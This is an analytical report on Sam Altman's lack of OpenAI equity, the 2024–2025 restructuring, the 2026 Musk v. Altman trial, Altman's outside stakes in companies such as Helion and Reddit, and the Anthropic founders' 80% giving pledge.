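Sutskever, Toner and McCauley left the board, while D'Angelo stayed and was joined by Taylor and Summers. Nadella and Altman had exchanged texts about candidates, and Microsoft proposed 14, but Lopatto (2026) reports that only one joined, Sue Desmond-Hellmann, a former head of the Gates Foundation. She became a director in March 2024, and Altman regained his seat that month, after the investigation ended.

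Rosie Campbell, who worked on AI safety at OpenAI until 2024, testified that the new directors lacked "the same kind of safety experience" as the ones they replaced. Taylor told the court that Altman had been "forthright with me and the other board members". *OpenAI the board expands*, a commentary from March 2024, argued that a board exists to decide whether to fire the chief executive and to choose its own future members, so prestige and business connections were irrelevant.

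By May 2026 the nonprofit's board had eight members, including Altman. Seven of them also made up the board of the for-profit company that the nonprofit was meant to oversee, and Altman was chief executive of both. Musk's lawyer asked him whether he could fire himself if he stepped out of line. Altman resisted the question for a while, then said, "I have no present intent of doing so." The seven other directors could still vote to remove him.

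## 2024 and 2025: a reported share grant and the end of the profit cap

The board that took over after Altman's return in November 2023 soon began to reconsider how OpenAI was organized. In September 2024, Altman said at an event in Turin that the directors had been thinking about a restructuring for "almost a year", according to NBC Boston's *Sam Altman tells OpenAI staff there's no plan for him to receive*. He had already told employees to expect a change in 2025, as Hays (2024) reported in *Sam Altman told OpenAI staff the company’s non-profit corporate structure will change*. The board was now reconsidering both the cap on investors' profits and Altman's lack of shares, which until then had helped make OpenAI's leaders look uninterested in getting rich.

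### What the press reported and what OpenAI denied

On 25 September, *OpenAI to remove non-profit control and give Sam Altman equity, sources say* (Reuters, 2024) described a plan to turn OpenAI's main business into a public benefit corporation that the nonprofit's board would no longer control. The nonprofit would keep a minority stake, OpenAI would try to remove the profit cap, and Altman would receive equity for the first time. The story relied on unnamed people familiar with the plan, who said lawyers and shareholders were still working it out. It was unclear how much equity Altman would get. OpenAI's spokesperson said the nonprofit would continue to exist, but the published statement did not mention Altman's equity.

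Bloomberg soon gave a figure, reporting that OpenAI was discussing a 7% stake for Altman (Bloomberg Law, *OpenAI Discusses Giving Altman 7% Stake in For-Profit Shift*, 2024). A longer version of the story, InvestmentNews' *OpenAI weighs shift to for-profit entity, 7% stake for Sam Altman* (2024), adds that the stake was still under negotiation and "could change or not materialize". Bloomberg was more cautious than Reuters, whose sources said that Altman would get shares.

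Altman responded at a video meeting for all staff on 26 September. Someone who attended told CNBC that he called reports of a "giant equity stake" "just not true" and added, "There are no current plans here." Bret Taylor, OpenAI's chairman, told CNBC that the board had discussed whether paying Altman in equity would benefit the company and its mission, but that "no specific figures have been discussed nor have any decisions been made".

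*Sam Altman denies reports he will get a gargantuan equity stake* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2024) describes the denial as contradicting the reports, but it contradicted them only in part. Taylor confirmed that the board was considering shares for Altman, which was the most important point in both stories. Altman denied a giant stake or a current plan, which did not rule out a smaller stake or a later plan.

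Taylor said that nobody had discussed a figure, while Bloomberg's sources said that OpenAI was discussing a 7% grant. They could both be right if executives and investors discussed the number without bringing it to the board, but there is no public evidence that this happened. Altman did not get the shares in the end, which fits his denial but would also fit a real proposal that OpenAI dropped after the press found out about it.

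It is also unclear whether Altman wanted the shares. One anonymous source told Goldman and colleagues that investors were "pushing hard" for him to have a stake and that he was resisting. According to the source, he was telling them not to invest if they didn't understand that his motivation was to reach helpful AGI faster. A former employee guessed that Altman was waiting for the new structure to settle in, after which the board and shareholders could decide what to offer him.

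### What 7% would have been worth

A 7% stake would have been worth $10.5 billion at the $150 billion valuation OpenAI was seeking in September 2024. By May 2026 OpenAI's valuation was $852 billion, according to KTVU's *Live updates*, and 7% of that is about $60 billion.

The second figure assumes that Altman would have kept a 7% share of the company. His share would probably have shrunk through dilution, because selling new shares to raise money reduces every existing owner's percentage. If new investors had bought 15% of the enlarged company, Altman's 7% would have become 5.95%, worth about $51 billion.

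Either sum is many times his wealth, which Forbes estimated at $3.1 billion in early 2026, as Fore (2026) notes in *OpenAI is paying workers $1.5 million in stock-based compensation on average*.

There is no public evidence that the board ever made Altman an offer, so we can't say that he turned down $60 billion. His decision in 2019 is a clearer case of giving up shares. Still, he had a very strong bargaining position after November 2023. His staff had threatened to leave with him, his investors wanted him to own shares, and his new board was willing to discuss it. A chief executive who badly wanted the money could probably have got a good deal of it. This is further evidence against greed as his motive, though not against a wish for power.

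### Why investors wanted him to own shares

Investors usually want a founder to have money at risk. Those helping to provide the $6.5 billion that OpenAI was raising in September 2024 might well also have wanted Altman to own shares so that it would be harder for him to leave, though none of them seems to have given this reason publicly. Companies often grant shares that the recipient earns over several years, so anyone who leaves early loses the shares not yet earned. Altman could have moved to Microsoft in November 2023 without giving up any shares, because he had none.

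A stake of 7% would have been ordinary for a founder. Karthee Madasamy, who runs the venture capital firm MFV Partners, told Goldman and colleagues that someone like Altman would typically still have 7% or more at that stage. He said it was unusual that Altman didn't already have equity. Jody Thelander, whose consulting firm tracks pay at private companies, also thought 7% was in line with what people in similar positions get.

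The timing would have been much less ordinary. Founders usually receive their shares when the company is worth almost nothing, and they take the risk that it will stay that way. Altman would have received his when investors already valued OpenAI at $150 billion. If OpenAI had created new shares for him, everyone else's stake would have shrunk by 7%. A nonprofit with 26%, for example, would then have held about 24.2%, a loss of $2.7 billion at that valuation.

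Supporters of a grant could answer that Altman had done a founder's work for nine years at very low pay. The founders' 2017 draft table had set aside 11.01% for him, and ordinary dilution could easily have reduced that to 7% by 2024.

More seriously, the grant would have given him a personal interest in the restructuring. As Reuters described the plan, his shares would be in the new for-profit company. He would have stood to gain $10.5 billion if the nonprofit board, on which he sat, agreed to give up control. Even if he had recused himself from the vote, he could still have influenced the negotiations.

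Altman's original reason for having no shares, that most directors needed to be disinterested, had also weakened. By September 2024 the board had nine members, and Brockman and Sutskever were no longer among them. If none of the others had a stake, Altman could have taken shares and the board would still have had eight disinterested directors. But if OpenAI's 2019 voting rule still applied, he would have lost his vote on payouts to investors.

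### The plan to end the nonprofit's control

In December 2024 OpenAI announced that a public benefit corporation would "run and control OpenAI's operations and business", as quoted by Not For Private Gain, a campaign critical of the restructuring. The nonprofit would hire its own staff and do charitable work in areas such as health care, education and science.

This proposal mattered much more for Altman's power than a 7% stake. The nonprofit's board had fired him in 2023, and the plan would have ended its control of the company he ran. Axios' *Where OpenAI's for-profit switcheroo leaves Sam Altman* (2025) describes making the company independent of that board as a big part of his original plan.

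A more innocent explanation is that OpenAI needed the money. Tens of billions of dollars in recent funding depended on a restructuring. An investment round led by the Japanese company SoftBank required OpenAI to finish one by the end of 2025, and an earlier round gave it two years. But OpenAI could meet these conditions without ending the nonprofit's control. Axios reports that OpenAI would still keep the money under the later plan, which preserved that control. The need for funding therefore explains why OpenAI wanted to restructure better than it explains why the company planned to end the nonprofit's control.

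Even so, the 7% stake in the plan would not have protected Altman from dismissal if the other shareholders wanted him gone. He would also have reported to a board that had to answer to investors, instead of one with no duty to make anyone rich. That might have suited him while the company was growing, but it could have put his job at risk if growth stopped.

State officials had the authority to challenge the plan. OpenAI's nonprofit is incorporated in Delaware, where the attorney general represents the people a charity is meant to benefit, in this case "all of humanity". The attorney general, Kathy Jennings, opened a review on 9 October 2024, two weeks after the Reuters story. Her office hired its own financial adviser and worked with Rob Bonta, the attorney general of California, where OpenAI has its headquarters.

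On 5 May 2025 OpenAI (2025) announced that the nonprofit would stay in control, a decision it said it made after hearing from civic leaders and talking with the two attorneys general. The Delaware Department of Justice's *AG Jennings completes review of OpenAI recapitalization* (2025) credits "engagement and prompting" by Jennings and Bonta. OpenAI's leaders had publicly proposed a different arrangement five months earlier, so the nonprofit's continued power to remove Altman is poor evidence that he wanted it to keep that power.

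### Why OpenAI removed the cap

The cap did not survive. In a letter to employees in May 2025, Altman wrote that it had made sense when it looked as though one organization might dominate AGI, but not "in a world of many great AGI companies". OpenAI would move to "a normal capital structure where everyone has stock". ("Everyone" turned out not to include Altman.)

This argument has some merit. A company that built AGI alone might collect a large part of the world's income, and a cap would stop its investors from keeping all of it. With several competitors, no single company is likely to earn as much. But the cap would cost investors money only if their returns exceeded it, so they had reason to want it removed only if they thought that might happen. Microsoft's stake, for example, was soon worth more on paper than its original cap allowed.

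Competition for investment is a better reason to drop the cap. Altman wrote that making OpenAI's services available to everyone currently required hundreds of billions of dollars and might eventually require trillions. Investors who disliked a limit on their returns could invest in other companies. Anthropic, for example, was already a public benefit corporation, a form that sets no such limit.

Removing the cap did not directly enrich Altman, since he had no shares of his own. It helped existing investors and made it easier for him to raise money for OpenAI. Greed therefore doesn't easily explain his part in the decision. He may have believed the mission needed enormous amounts of money, wanted to lead a bigger and more influential company, or both.

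Altman had presented the profit cap to the Senate in 2023 as legally binding, and two and a half years later it was gone. OpenAI had never promised to keep the cap, so it did not strictly break a promise. But the people the cap restrained were able to negotiate its removal, which makes it much weaker evidence of restraint than it seemed at the hearing.

### The new structure

OpenAI completed the restructuring on 28 October 2025. The nonprofit became the OpenAI Foundation, and the business became OpenAI Group, a public benefit corporation. The result differed from the reported plan in two important ways:

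| | Plan reported in September 2024 | Result in October 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Form of the business | Public benefit corporation | Public benefit corporation |
| Control | Nonprofit loses control | Nonprofit keeps control |
| Nonprofit's stake | A minority, size not given | 26%, plus a right to more shares |
| Cap on investors' profits | Removed | Removed |
| Altman's shares | His first grant | None |

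Microsoft held about 27% of the new company, and employees, former employees and other investors held 47%. OpenAI says they all own the same kind of ordinary stock. The Foundation held the remaining 26%, worth about $130 billion according to *Built to benefit everyone* (Taylor, 2025).

Besides its ordinary stake, the Foundation has a warrant, a right to buy shares in the future at a set price. The warrant gives it more shares if OpenAI's share price has risen more than tenfold after 15 years, which would take growth of almost 17% a year. If the number of shares stayed the same, the company would then be worth over $5 trillion. The warrant partly preserves the 2019 idea that the charity should gain most from extraordinary success, but it is hard to judge how much, because OpenAI describes the extra equity only as "significant".

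The Foundation also has special Class N shares, which give it the sole power to appoint OpenAI Group's directors and the power to remove them. An ordinary share grant would therefore have made Altman much richer without giving him any right to choose the directors who supervise him.

Critics doubt that the Foundation will use its power. Robert Weissman, co-president of the advocacy group Public Citizen, called its control "illusory" and said there was no evidence of the nonprofit "ever imposing its values on the for-profit", according to The Philadelphia Inquirer (2025). Axios judged that the board could in theory fire Altman again, as it did in November 2023, but that this was extremely unlikely because the board was "now much more tightly under" Altman's control. It gave little evidence for this beyond the change in membership. The old board did try to impose its values in 2023, but it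 failed, which arguably supports Weissman's point more than if it had never tried.

The new structure also gives Altman some influence over a fortune he doesn't own, because he is one of the directors who oversee the Foundation's spending. At the end of 2025 the Foundation held about $140 billion in OpenAI equity and $27 billion in rights to further shares, according to EconoTimes' *OpenAI Foundation Held About $167 Billion in OpenAI Equity and Share Rights*. It gave out about $41 million in grants that year, though it has promised to spend $25 billion on health and on protecting society from the risks of AI.

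### Whether Altman could still receive shares

OpenAI said on the day it completed the restructuring that Altman would not get a stake in the new company (Sophia, 2025, *OpenAI says CEO Altman will not get a stake in newly restructured*, Reuters). The statement did not rule out a later grant.

The attorneys general did not rule out a share grant either. None of the eight commitments in the Delaware announcement concerns executives' pay or shares. The California Attorney General's (2025) agreement with OpenAI has 28 numbered paragraphs, and none limits what Altman may own. OpenAI must give California 21 days' notice before the nonprofit consents to certain major changes, such as a change of control or mission, but a share grant to the chief executive is not on the list.

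The California agreement does affect who would decide. OpenAI Group must have a compensation committee made up only of independent directors, so Altman can't sit on it. Most of the board must also be independent. Independent directors can't be employees or managers, or have any interest that could compromise their judgment. The board itself decides whether a director has such an interest.

Under the old definition that Toner described, Altman could count as independent because he had no financial interest in OpenAI. He can't count as independent on OpenAI Group's board, even without owning shares, because he works for the company.

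The agreement also requires the company's directors to consider only the mission, and not shareholders' financial interests, when they decide questions of safety and security. As written, this is stricter than the cap, which limited how much investors could earn but let directors consider those earnings in their decisions. It is also harder to enforce, because a director who delays or releases a model can nearly always give a reason that fits the mission, whereas an accountant can check whether a payment exceeds a limit. If Altman did receive a large stake, the rule would require him to ignore it in these decisions, but outsiders would have trouble knowing whether he had.

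Fore reported in February 2026 that Altman still had no equity, while OpenAI's roughly 4,000 employees had received stock awards averaging $1.5 million each in 2025. Dina reports that in an interview published by Vanity Fair in October 2026, Altman confirmed he still had no direct equity, though by then he regretted it. No grant had been reported by early December 2026.

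## Spring 2026: Altman's indirect stakes and outside investments in court

Altman still owned no OpenAI shares in his own name when he testified in Oakland, California, on 12 May 2026. Elon Musk's lawyers asked how else he might profit from the company, through his interest in a fund that had invested in OpenAI and his stakes in companies that do business with it.

### The lawsuit and the verdict

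Musk sued OpenAI, Altman and Brockman in 2024. He claimed that they had broken a charitable trust, meaning a legal duty to use his donations for the charity's stated purpose, and had enriched themselves by turning OpenAI into a business. He also accused Microsoft of helping them. By the trial, he wanted the court to remove Altman and Brockman from their posts, undo OpenAI's October 2025 restructuring and send its charity a sum that news reports put at $130 billion to $150 billion. OpenAI replied that Musk had wanted a for-profit company himself and sued only after he failed to get control of it, according to Wang's *Musk v. Altman live updates* (2026).

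On 18 May, after three weeks of testimony, the nine jurors took two hours to decide unanimously that Musk had missed the three-year deadline for bringing his claims. Their verdict was advisory, but Judge Yvonne Gonzalez Rogers accepted it and dismissed the claims against all defendants, as Goldman (2026) reports in *Jury rules against Elon Musk in $150 billion lawsuit against OpenAI*.

The jurors did not decide whether anyone had enriched himself, so their verdict is not evidence for or against that charge against Altman. Musk called the outcome a "calendar technicality" and announced the next day that he would appeal to the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for the western United States, according to The Decoder's *Elon Musk appeals $134 billion OpenAI loss* (2026). Gonzalez Rogers had already suggested that an appeal would be difficult because the jury had decided a question of fact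 with "a substantial amount of evidence" to support its answer. The Ninth Circuit does not appear to have ruled by early December 2026.

### Altman's interest through Y Combinator

Bloomberg reports that Altman confirmed in court that he has an indirect interest in OpenAI through Y Combinator. When such a fund sells its shares at a profit, its investors split the proceeds after the managers take their fees.

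Before fees, the value of one investor's interest is:

value of the interest = value of the company × fund's share of the company × investor's share of the fund

Investors valued OpenAI at $852 billion in May 2026. An unnamed source who knows several of those investors told the technology blogger Gruber (2026) that Y Combinator owns about 0.6% of the company. That stake would be worth about $5.1 billion. Altman's share of the fund isn't public, so the percentages in this table are invented.

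| Invented share of the fund | Value of the interest in June 2023, with OpenAI at $27 billion | Value in May 2026, with OpenAI at $852 billion |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | $162,000 | $5.1 million |
| 1% | $1.6 million | $51 million |
| 5% | $8.1 million | $256 million |

The 0.6% estimate comes from one anonymous source. Y Combinator probably owned a larger percentage in 2023, before OpenAI sold more shares to other investors. As a former head of Y Combinator, Altman may also receive part of the managers' share of the profits, which would make his interest larger than his own investment suggests.

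Even so, going by the table, an interest worth $1.6 million around the time of the Senate hearing could have grown more than thirtyfold in three years, to $51 million, without Altman doing anything to increase it. That would still be only about 1% of his wealth, which Forbes put at $4 billion in May 2026.

Gruber was mainly interested in Paul Graham, who co-founded Y Combinator with his wife and others and whom journalists often quote about Altman's character. He argued that journalists who quote Graham about Altman should mention Graham's financial interest, which is reasonable. But he also wrote that Graham personally has billions of dollars at stake. That doesn't follow from his $5.1 billion estimate, because the money would belong to everyone with a share in Y Combinator's holding, and Gruber had no figure for Graham's part.

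### The Sequoia fund and the OpenAI Startup Fund

Altman once had another indirect interest in OpenAI through a fund run by the venture capital firm Sequoia, TechCrunch reported in December 2024. According to Burleigh (2025) in *OpenAI may soon be the most valuable private company*, an OpenAI spokesperson told TechCrunch that the holding was less than a fraction of a percent and that Altman had already sold it. Burleigh describes the Sequoia and Y Combinator holdings as if they were one, but they must have been separate, because Altman testified in 2026 that he still had his interest through Y Combinator.

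"Less than a fraction of a percent" could describe a wide range of amounts. At the $150 billion valuation OpenAI was seeking in September 2024, half of one percent would have been worth $750 million, and a thousandth of one percent would have been worth $1.5 million. Altman called his interest "quite insignificant", which suggests it was much closer to the lower figure.

It is unclear when he sold it. If he still had it in May 2023, he had two indirect interests in OpenAI when he told the Senate that he had no equity. His answer would then have been somewhat more incomplete than it seemed at the time, when the public knew only about the interest through Y Combinator.

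Altman also legally owned the OpenAI Startup Fund, but it gave him no stake in OpenAI. The fund invests in other startups, such as Harvey, which makes AI tools for lawyers, and the language-learning app Speak. It started at the end of 2021 with $175 million, some of it from Microsoft, and its assets later grew to more than $325 million, according to The Decoder's *Sam Altman has handed over control of OpenAI startup fund*.

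In spring 2024 a regulatory filing showed that Ian Hathaway, a partner in the fund since its launch, had replaced Altman as its manager. Quartz reports that OpenAI called Altman's role "a temporary arrangement" with "no personal investment or financial interest from Sam". The company said it had put the fund under his legal control only to get it running as quickly as possible.

A venture fund's general partner chooses the investments and usually takes a share of the profits, but can agree not to. If OpenAI's account is right, Altman controlled the Startup Fund but had no right to its profits. By 2023, he no longer ran Y Combinator but had a right to profits there.

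OpenAI's explanation covers money but doesn't settle the question of control. The temporary arrangement lasted more than two years, and the directors didn't know about it for part of that time. According to Rude Vulture, which is not a strong source, a witness said in a deposition that they found out after entrepreneurs and investors at a gathering asked Adam D'Angelo about possible conflicts of interest. D'Angelo then asked the other directors about the fund. Their ignorance is more troubling than any profit Altman might have made, because a board can't supervise a power it doesn't know its chief executive has.

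### The questions about his Senate testimony

Musk's lead lawyer, Steven Molo, began his cross-examination by asking Altman whether he was completely trustworthy. Altman said, "I believe so," then changed his answer to yes. Molo then listed so many people who had accused Altman of deception that the judge told him he had made his point, according to The Ringer's *Do You Always Tell the Truth?* (2026).

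Molo also challenged Altman's 2023 statement to the Senate that he had no equity in OpenAI, because Altman had not mentioned his indirect interest. According to TechCrunch's *Who trusts Sam Altman?* (2026), Altman replied that people understand well enough what it means to be a passive investor in a fund, implying that listeners wouldn't expect "equity" to include such an interest.

Securities law partly supports this reply, because a passive investor in a fund usually doesn't count as the beneficial owner of its shares. But that test is mainly about control, whereas Senator Kennedy had asked Altman whether he made a lot of money. A senator or a viewer at home also seems unlikely to know how investors in a start-up fund normally describe what they own.

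If Y Combinator invested in OpenAI before Altman stopped running Y Combinator in 2019, he was passive by the time he testified, but not when the firm he led made the investment. Marcus made a similar point in 2023, when he argued that Altman must have known about the stake.

Tech Brew summed up Molo's suggestion by writing that Altman had denied having an equity stake "when, it now appears, he did". This makes the testimony sound newer than it was. The New York Times had reported the Y Combinator interest before the Senate hearing, and Altman confirmed it in court.

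His lawyers filed a brief accusing Molo of "a parade of unsubstantiated allegations", and OpenAI's lead lawyer, William Savitt, called the cross-examination character assassination. Their objection hardly applies to the Senate testimony, since Altman agreed that he had the interest. The two sides disagreed about whether leaving it out was misleading.

Another of Molo's questions was more relevant to whether Altman wanted power. He asked what Brockman and Sutskever had meant in 2017 when they asked how AGI related to Altman's "political goals". Altman said he had been thinking of running for governor of California, The Mendocino Voice reports. He was therefore considering one of the most powerful elected offices in the country during the same months that he was pressing to be chief executive of the proposed company. A person with no interest in power would be unlikely to consider running,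 though people seek office for good reasons as well as bad ones, and Altman never ran.

Altman also told the court why he hadn't believed Musk's promise to give up control of OpenAI over time. Wang reports him saying that, in his experience with start-ups, leaders rarely gave up power over a successful company. If Altman is right, the same caution should apply to anyone who runs OpenAI.

### Companies that do business with OpenAI

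Altman's stakes in other companies are worth far more than any plausible estimate of his interest through Y Combinator. Molo showed the court a list of nine companies that had done business with OpenAI, with the value of Altman's holdings at the end of 2025. Reuters' *OpenAI chief Altman has over $2 billion stake in companies* (2026) gives these details:

| Company | Business | Altman's stake on 31 December 2025 |
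|---|---|---|
| Helion Energy | Fusion power | $1.7 billion |
| Stripe | Financial software | $633 million |
| Retro Biosciences | Anti-aging drugs | $258 million |
| Cerebras | Computer chips | $3.2 million |
| Lattice | Software for managing staff | Not reported |
| Humane | AI devices | Not reported |
| Software Applications | AI software | Not reported |
| Formation Bio | AI for drug development | Not reported |
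| Reddit | Social media | Already sold |

The three largest stakes add up to about $2.6 billion, or roughly 65% of Forbes's estimate of Altman's wealth. The comparison is imprecise because private companies are hard to value and the figures come from different dates, but it suggests that most of his wealth was in companies that had some kind of deal with OpenAI.

The $2.6 billion is the full value of Altman's stakes in these companies, not the amount he gained from their dealings with OpenAI. Some of them, such as Stripe, which handles payments for a huge number of businesses, would be worth nearly as much if OpenAI had never dealt with them. To estimate how much a deal benefited Altman, we would need to know how much it added to the other company's value.

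Overlaps like these are also hard to avoid for someone who invests as widely as Altman does. He said in 2024 that his venture funds had invested in more than 400 companies, according to Burleigh. OpenAI sells software to businesses in almost every industry and buys enormous amounts of computing and energy, so it was bound to do business with some of those companies.

A stake in a supplier can give a chief executive a reason to act against the company's interests, whereas a stake in the company itself usually doesn't. Suppose OpenAI overpays a supplier by $100 million, and this raises the supplier's value by the same amount. A chief executive who owns a third of the supplier gains about $33 million. The overpayment would cost them $7 million if they also owned 7% of OpenAI, but nothing if they owned no shares in it.

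So Altman's lack of equity made this kind of conflict slightly worse. In June 2023 he said in Abu Dhabi that he liked being "non-conflicted". He may have meant only that he didn't own OpenAI shares, but he was then chairman of a company that wanted to sell energy to AI data centers, and he had invested $375 million in it.

### Helion

That company was Helion, a start-up in Everett, Washington, that is trying to build the first fusion power plant. Fusion generates energy by joining atomic nuclei. Helion has no revenue, and no company has yet shown that fusion can produce electricity at a commercial price.

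Altman was friends with Helion's founders and recruited the company into Y Combinator. He first invested in 2015 and became chairman of its board that year. In 2021 he provided $375 million of a $500 million investment round. By late 2025 he owned about a third of the company, a stake worth about $1.65 billion, according to GeekWire.

Altman testified that in late 2022 he asked OpenAI's board to explore working with Helion and vouched for it as a good deal. The companies signed their first agreement in 2024 to secure future energy for OpenAI. OpenAI has never received power from Helion, and Altman described the agreement as an opportunity to buy some later. The companies signed a second agreement in March 2026, and Altman said he knew about it but not its details.

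Altman told the court that he did not sign the agreement and that in 2024 he was "recused from it on both sides". When Molo asked what the recusal meant in practice, Altman said it covered "the decision to proceed and the final approval of terms". Under a recusal of that scope, he could still propose the deal, tell the directors that it was a good one and influence how OpenAI thought about energy. He also agreed that he spent "a huge percentage" of his time at OpenAI securing energy and computing power, and until March 2026 he did so while chairing Helion's board.

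A larger proposal shows how much money could depend on when Altman recuses himself. In April 2026 the Wall Street Journal reported that Altman had proposed that OpenAI invest about $500 million in Helion at a valuation of about $35 billion. Helion's previous valuation was $5.4 billion. The House Oversight Committee (2026) quoted the report in a letter to Altman.

At a valuation of $35 billion, $500 million would have bought about 1.4% of Helion. At the same price per share, Altman's stake would have risen from $1.65 billion to about $10.5 billion. On paper, he would have gained almost $9 billion from a purchase by the company he ran. That gain is close to what the 7% stake in OpenAI that Bloomberg reported in 2024 would have been worth at the time.

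Altman couldn't easily have turned a paper gain of that size into cash, and Helion might have deserved a higher valuation, since it had begun building its first plant in the summer of 2025. But a chief executive with this much to gain shouldn't have proposed the price. According to the Journal's report, some OpenAI employees found the proposal unnerving and avoided a chat channel about it because they worried that their comments might end up in court. If so, Altman's position affected employees even before the board had anything to vote on.

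OpenAI has a reasonable case for dealing with Helion. It needs a lot of electricity, and Microsoft has separately agreed to buy power from Helion's first plant starting in 2028. Microsoft is a close partner of OpenAI, but it had no obvious reason to do Altman a favor at its own expense, so its agreement is some evidence that Helion is more than a pet project. A Helion spokesperson said that Altman had recused himself from a potential deal with OpenAI and had left Helion's board in March 2026 so that the companies could explore working together.

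Altman's duty to act in Helion's interests ended when he left the board, but he kept his shares. As chairman and the owner of about a third of the company, he had a large financial stake and a strong say in how it was run. His lack of shares in OpenAI therefore can't reflect a general reluctance to own or control companies.

### Reddit and Cerebras

In May 2024 OpenAI agreed to a deal for Reddit's data, reportedly worth $200 million. Altman was on Reddit's board until 2022, and his holdings in Reddit were worth more than $600 million on the day it went public in 2024. If he still had all of them when the deal was announced, every 1% rise in Reddit's share price would have made him about $6 million richer.

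Molo said that Altman had an "obvious conflict" in leading the negotiations. Altman answered that the deal had come out of mediation under the threat of legal action, and that the board had asked him to take part because he knew the most about the matter. He said that other people were in the room with him and that the board was to approve the final terms. He called this "a well-discussed standard corporate recusal".

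The board's request and the threat of a lawsuit make his involvement easier to understand. But he negotiated the price for the buyer while owning part of the seller, which most people would not call recusal. A director who sees only the final terms may be unable to tell whether a tougher negotiator would have got better ones.

Molo's questions about Cerebras were much weaker. OpenAI made a $10 billion computing deal with the company, but Altman's stake was worth only $3.2 million. Even if the deal had doubled Cerebras's value, his gain would have been less than a thousandth of his wealth, so it would be surprising if he had risked OpenAI's computing supply for it.

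The list in court covered companies that had already done business with OpenAI, so it left out deals that had not gone through. According to GeekWire, the Wall Street Journal reported that Altman approached the rocket maker Stoke Space in summer 2025 about working with OpenAI on data centers in space. He is an investor in Stoke through his family office, a firm that manages a wealthy person's money.

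### What OpenAI's board could check

Altman's general defense was that he had fully disclosed his conflicts of interest and recused himself where appropriate. Delaware law normally protects deals that informed, disinterested directors approve in good faith. It doesn't require a chief executive to sell every outside investment or to stay out of every conversation about a company he partly owns.

The strength of this defense depends on what the directors knew. According to the Journal, the board that fired Altman in 2023 was concerned that it knew too little about his personal investments to tell how he might benefit from OpenAI's deals. The board that replaced it set up an audit committee to review conflicts involving directors and officers, which was an improvement. But OpenAI has not said how the committee works, so outsiders can't tell whether it examines deals early or only approves the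 final terms.

Brockman disclosed at the trial that his stake in OpenAI was worth nearly $30 billion, about 3.5% of the company. He also has stakes in two start-ups that Altman backed and owns a percentage of Altman's family fund, according to the House Oversight Committee's letter.

Brockman was a director in late 2022, when Altman asked the board to explore a deal with Helion. If Brockman already had a share of the family fund, and the fund had money in Helion, he too would have had an interest in the deal, but neither point is established. OpenAI's rules at the time relied on directors without stakes in OpenAI to make decisions in which investors' interests might conflict with its mission. Such a rule would not identify conflicts from shared investments in other companies.

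The size of Brockman's stake also gives some idea of what Altman gave up, as does Sutskever's, which was worth about $7 billion. Altman had run the company since 2019, so a stake of his own would very likely have been worth billions. Through his outside investments, he stood to gain or lose a lot of money from some of OpenAI's decisions, but he still made a sacrifice by taking no shares. He made most of those investments with money he already had, and he could have held OpenAI shares as well.

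### The official inquiries and the accusers' interests

The House Oversight Committee wrote to Altman on 8 May, four days before he testified. Its chairman, James Comer, a Republican from Kentucky, said the committee was investigating whether money from nonprofits was artificially raising the value of companies in which the nonprofits' leaders had an interest. He asked for a briefing on OpenAI's audit committee, all documents about that committee since 2015, and OpenAI's current and past policies on conflicts of interest, all by 22 May.

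On the day of Altman's testimony, ten Republican state attorneys general asked the SEC to scrutinize OpenAI's documents before the company sold shares to the public. They wrote that Altman's conduct "raises serious legal questions and demands close scrutiny". They represented Alabama, Arkansas, Florida, Idaho, Iowa, Louisiana, Montana, Nebraska, Oklahoma and West Virginia. The attorneys general of Delaware and California, who had spent about a year examining OpenAI's restructuring, were not among them. Reuters reports that the SEC declined to comment.

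Musk had reasons to want Altman out. He owned a competing AI company, and in 2025 he had made an unsolicited $97 billion offer for control of OpenAI. Shortly before jury selection, he reportedly tried to settle the case. When Altman and Brockman refused, he told them they would become "the most hated men in America". A few hours after Altman testified, news outlets reported that Musk was flying to China with President Trump on Air Force One, according to The Ringer.

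Musk's closeness to a Republican president gives some reason to wonder whether the Republican officials were entirely impartial, though there is no public evidence that he asked any of them to act. They also had a legitimate subject to investigate, because a charity controls OpenAI, and OpenAI's chief executive had asked its board to consider a deal with a company in which he was a major investor.

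The accusers' motives are a good reason to distrust their descriptions of Altman's character and to be careful with claims that nobody tested in court, such as the details of the proposed $500 million investment. Those motives matter much less for the central facts about Helion, because Altman confirmed under oath how much of the company he owned and that he had recommended it to OpenAI's directors. As of early December 2026, neither the House committee nor the SEC appears to have announced any findings about his investments.

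## 2021 to 2026: leaders who own shares and say money is not their aim

Altman told a Senate committee that he had no equity in OpenAI, but most heads of large AI companies own shares in theirs. Dario Amodei of Anthropic, Elon Musk of Tesla and SpaceX, Mark Zuckerberg of Meta and Liang Wenfeng of the Chinese company DeepSeek all have large stakes. Each has either said that money isn't what drives him or promised to give most of his money away. Their claims are in one way easier to test than Altman's, because a leader who parts with shares has to decide whether to give up the votes that come with them.

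### The pledge by Anthropic's founders

Anthropic's seven co-founders left OpenAI to start the company in January 2021. Amodei, the chief executive, has said that they split ownership fairly evenly, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic is preparing supervoting shares for its founders before the IPO*. He made a concession by doing so, since the founder who runs a company often gets much more than the others. In 2017, Musk had wanted more than half of the company that OpenAI's founders were planning.

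On 26 January 2026 Amodei published *The Adolescence of Technology*, a long essay on the dangers of AI. In it he wrote that he and his co-founders had pledged to donate 80% of their wealth. He was worried about "a level of wealth concentration that will break society". He also criticized wealthy people, especially in the technology industry, who dismiss philanthropy as fraudulent or useless. NDTV's *Co-Founders Pledged To Donate 80% Of Our Wealth* reports that he called their attitude "cynical and nihilistic".

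The founders repeated the promise, in narrower terms, in the registration statement that Anthropic filed on 26 October, before it sold shares to the public. Sataua (2026), in *Anthropic’s founders’ 80% giving pledge could be worth nearly $80 billion*, quotes the pledge from the filing: each founder has "pledged to dedicate 80% of their personal equity in Anthropic to philanthropic causes". That excludes salaries and other investments, which "wealth" would include. The difference is small for people whose fortunes are almost entirely in Anthropic shares, but Amodei received nearly $18 million in 2025, according to a Reuters story republished as Ya Libnan's *Anthropic leaders to control AI lab via ‘Founder LLC’* (2026).

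The pledges are not binding, so no charity could sue if a founder changed their mind. The filing describes them as "voluntary, revocable expressions" of intent, the phrase from which Canelakes (2026) takes the title *'Voluntary, revocable'*. The founders have not decided when they will give, how much at a time, or to whom.

There is some evidence that they mean it. When Amodei published his essay, Forbes put each founder's wealth at about $3.7 billion, as Fortune (2026) reported, so the promised 80% was about $3 billion. By late November that share was worth more than five times as much, and the founders had since reaffirmed the promise. Amodei has also already placed 4.6 million shares in donor-advised funds, according to the filing, as reported by Lichtenberg (2026) in *Anthropic’s 7 co-founders are each worth $14 billion already*. Those shares were worth about $400 million in late November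 and made up roughly 2% of his original holding.

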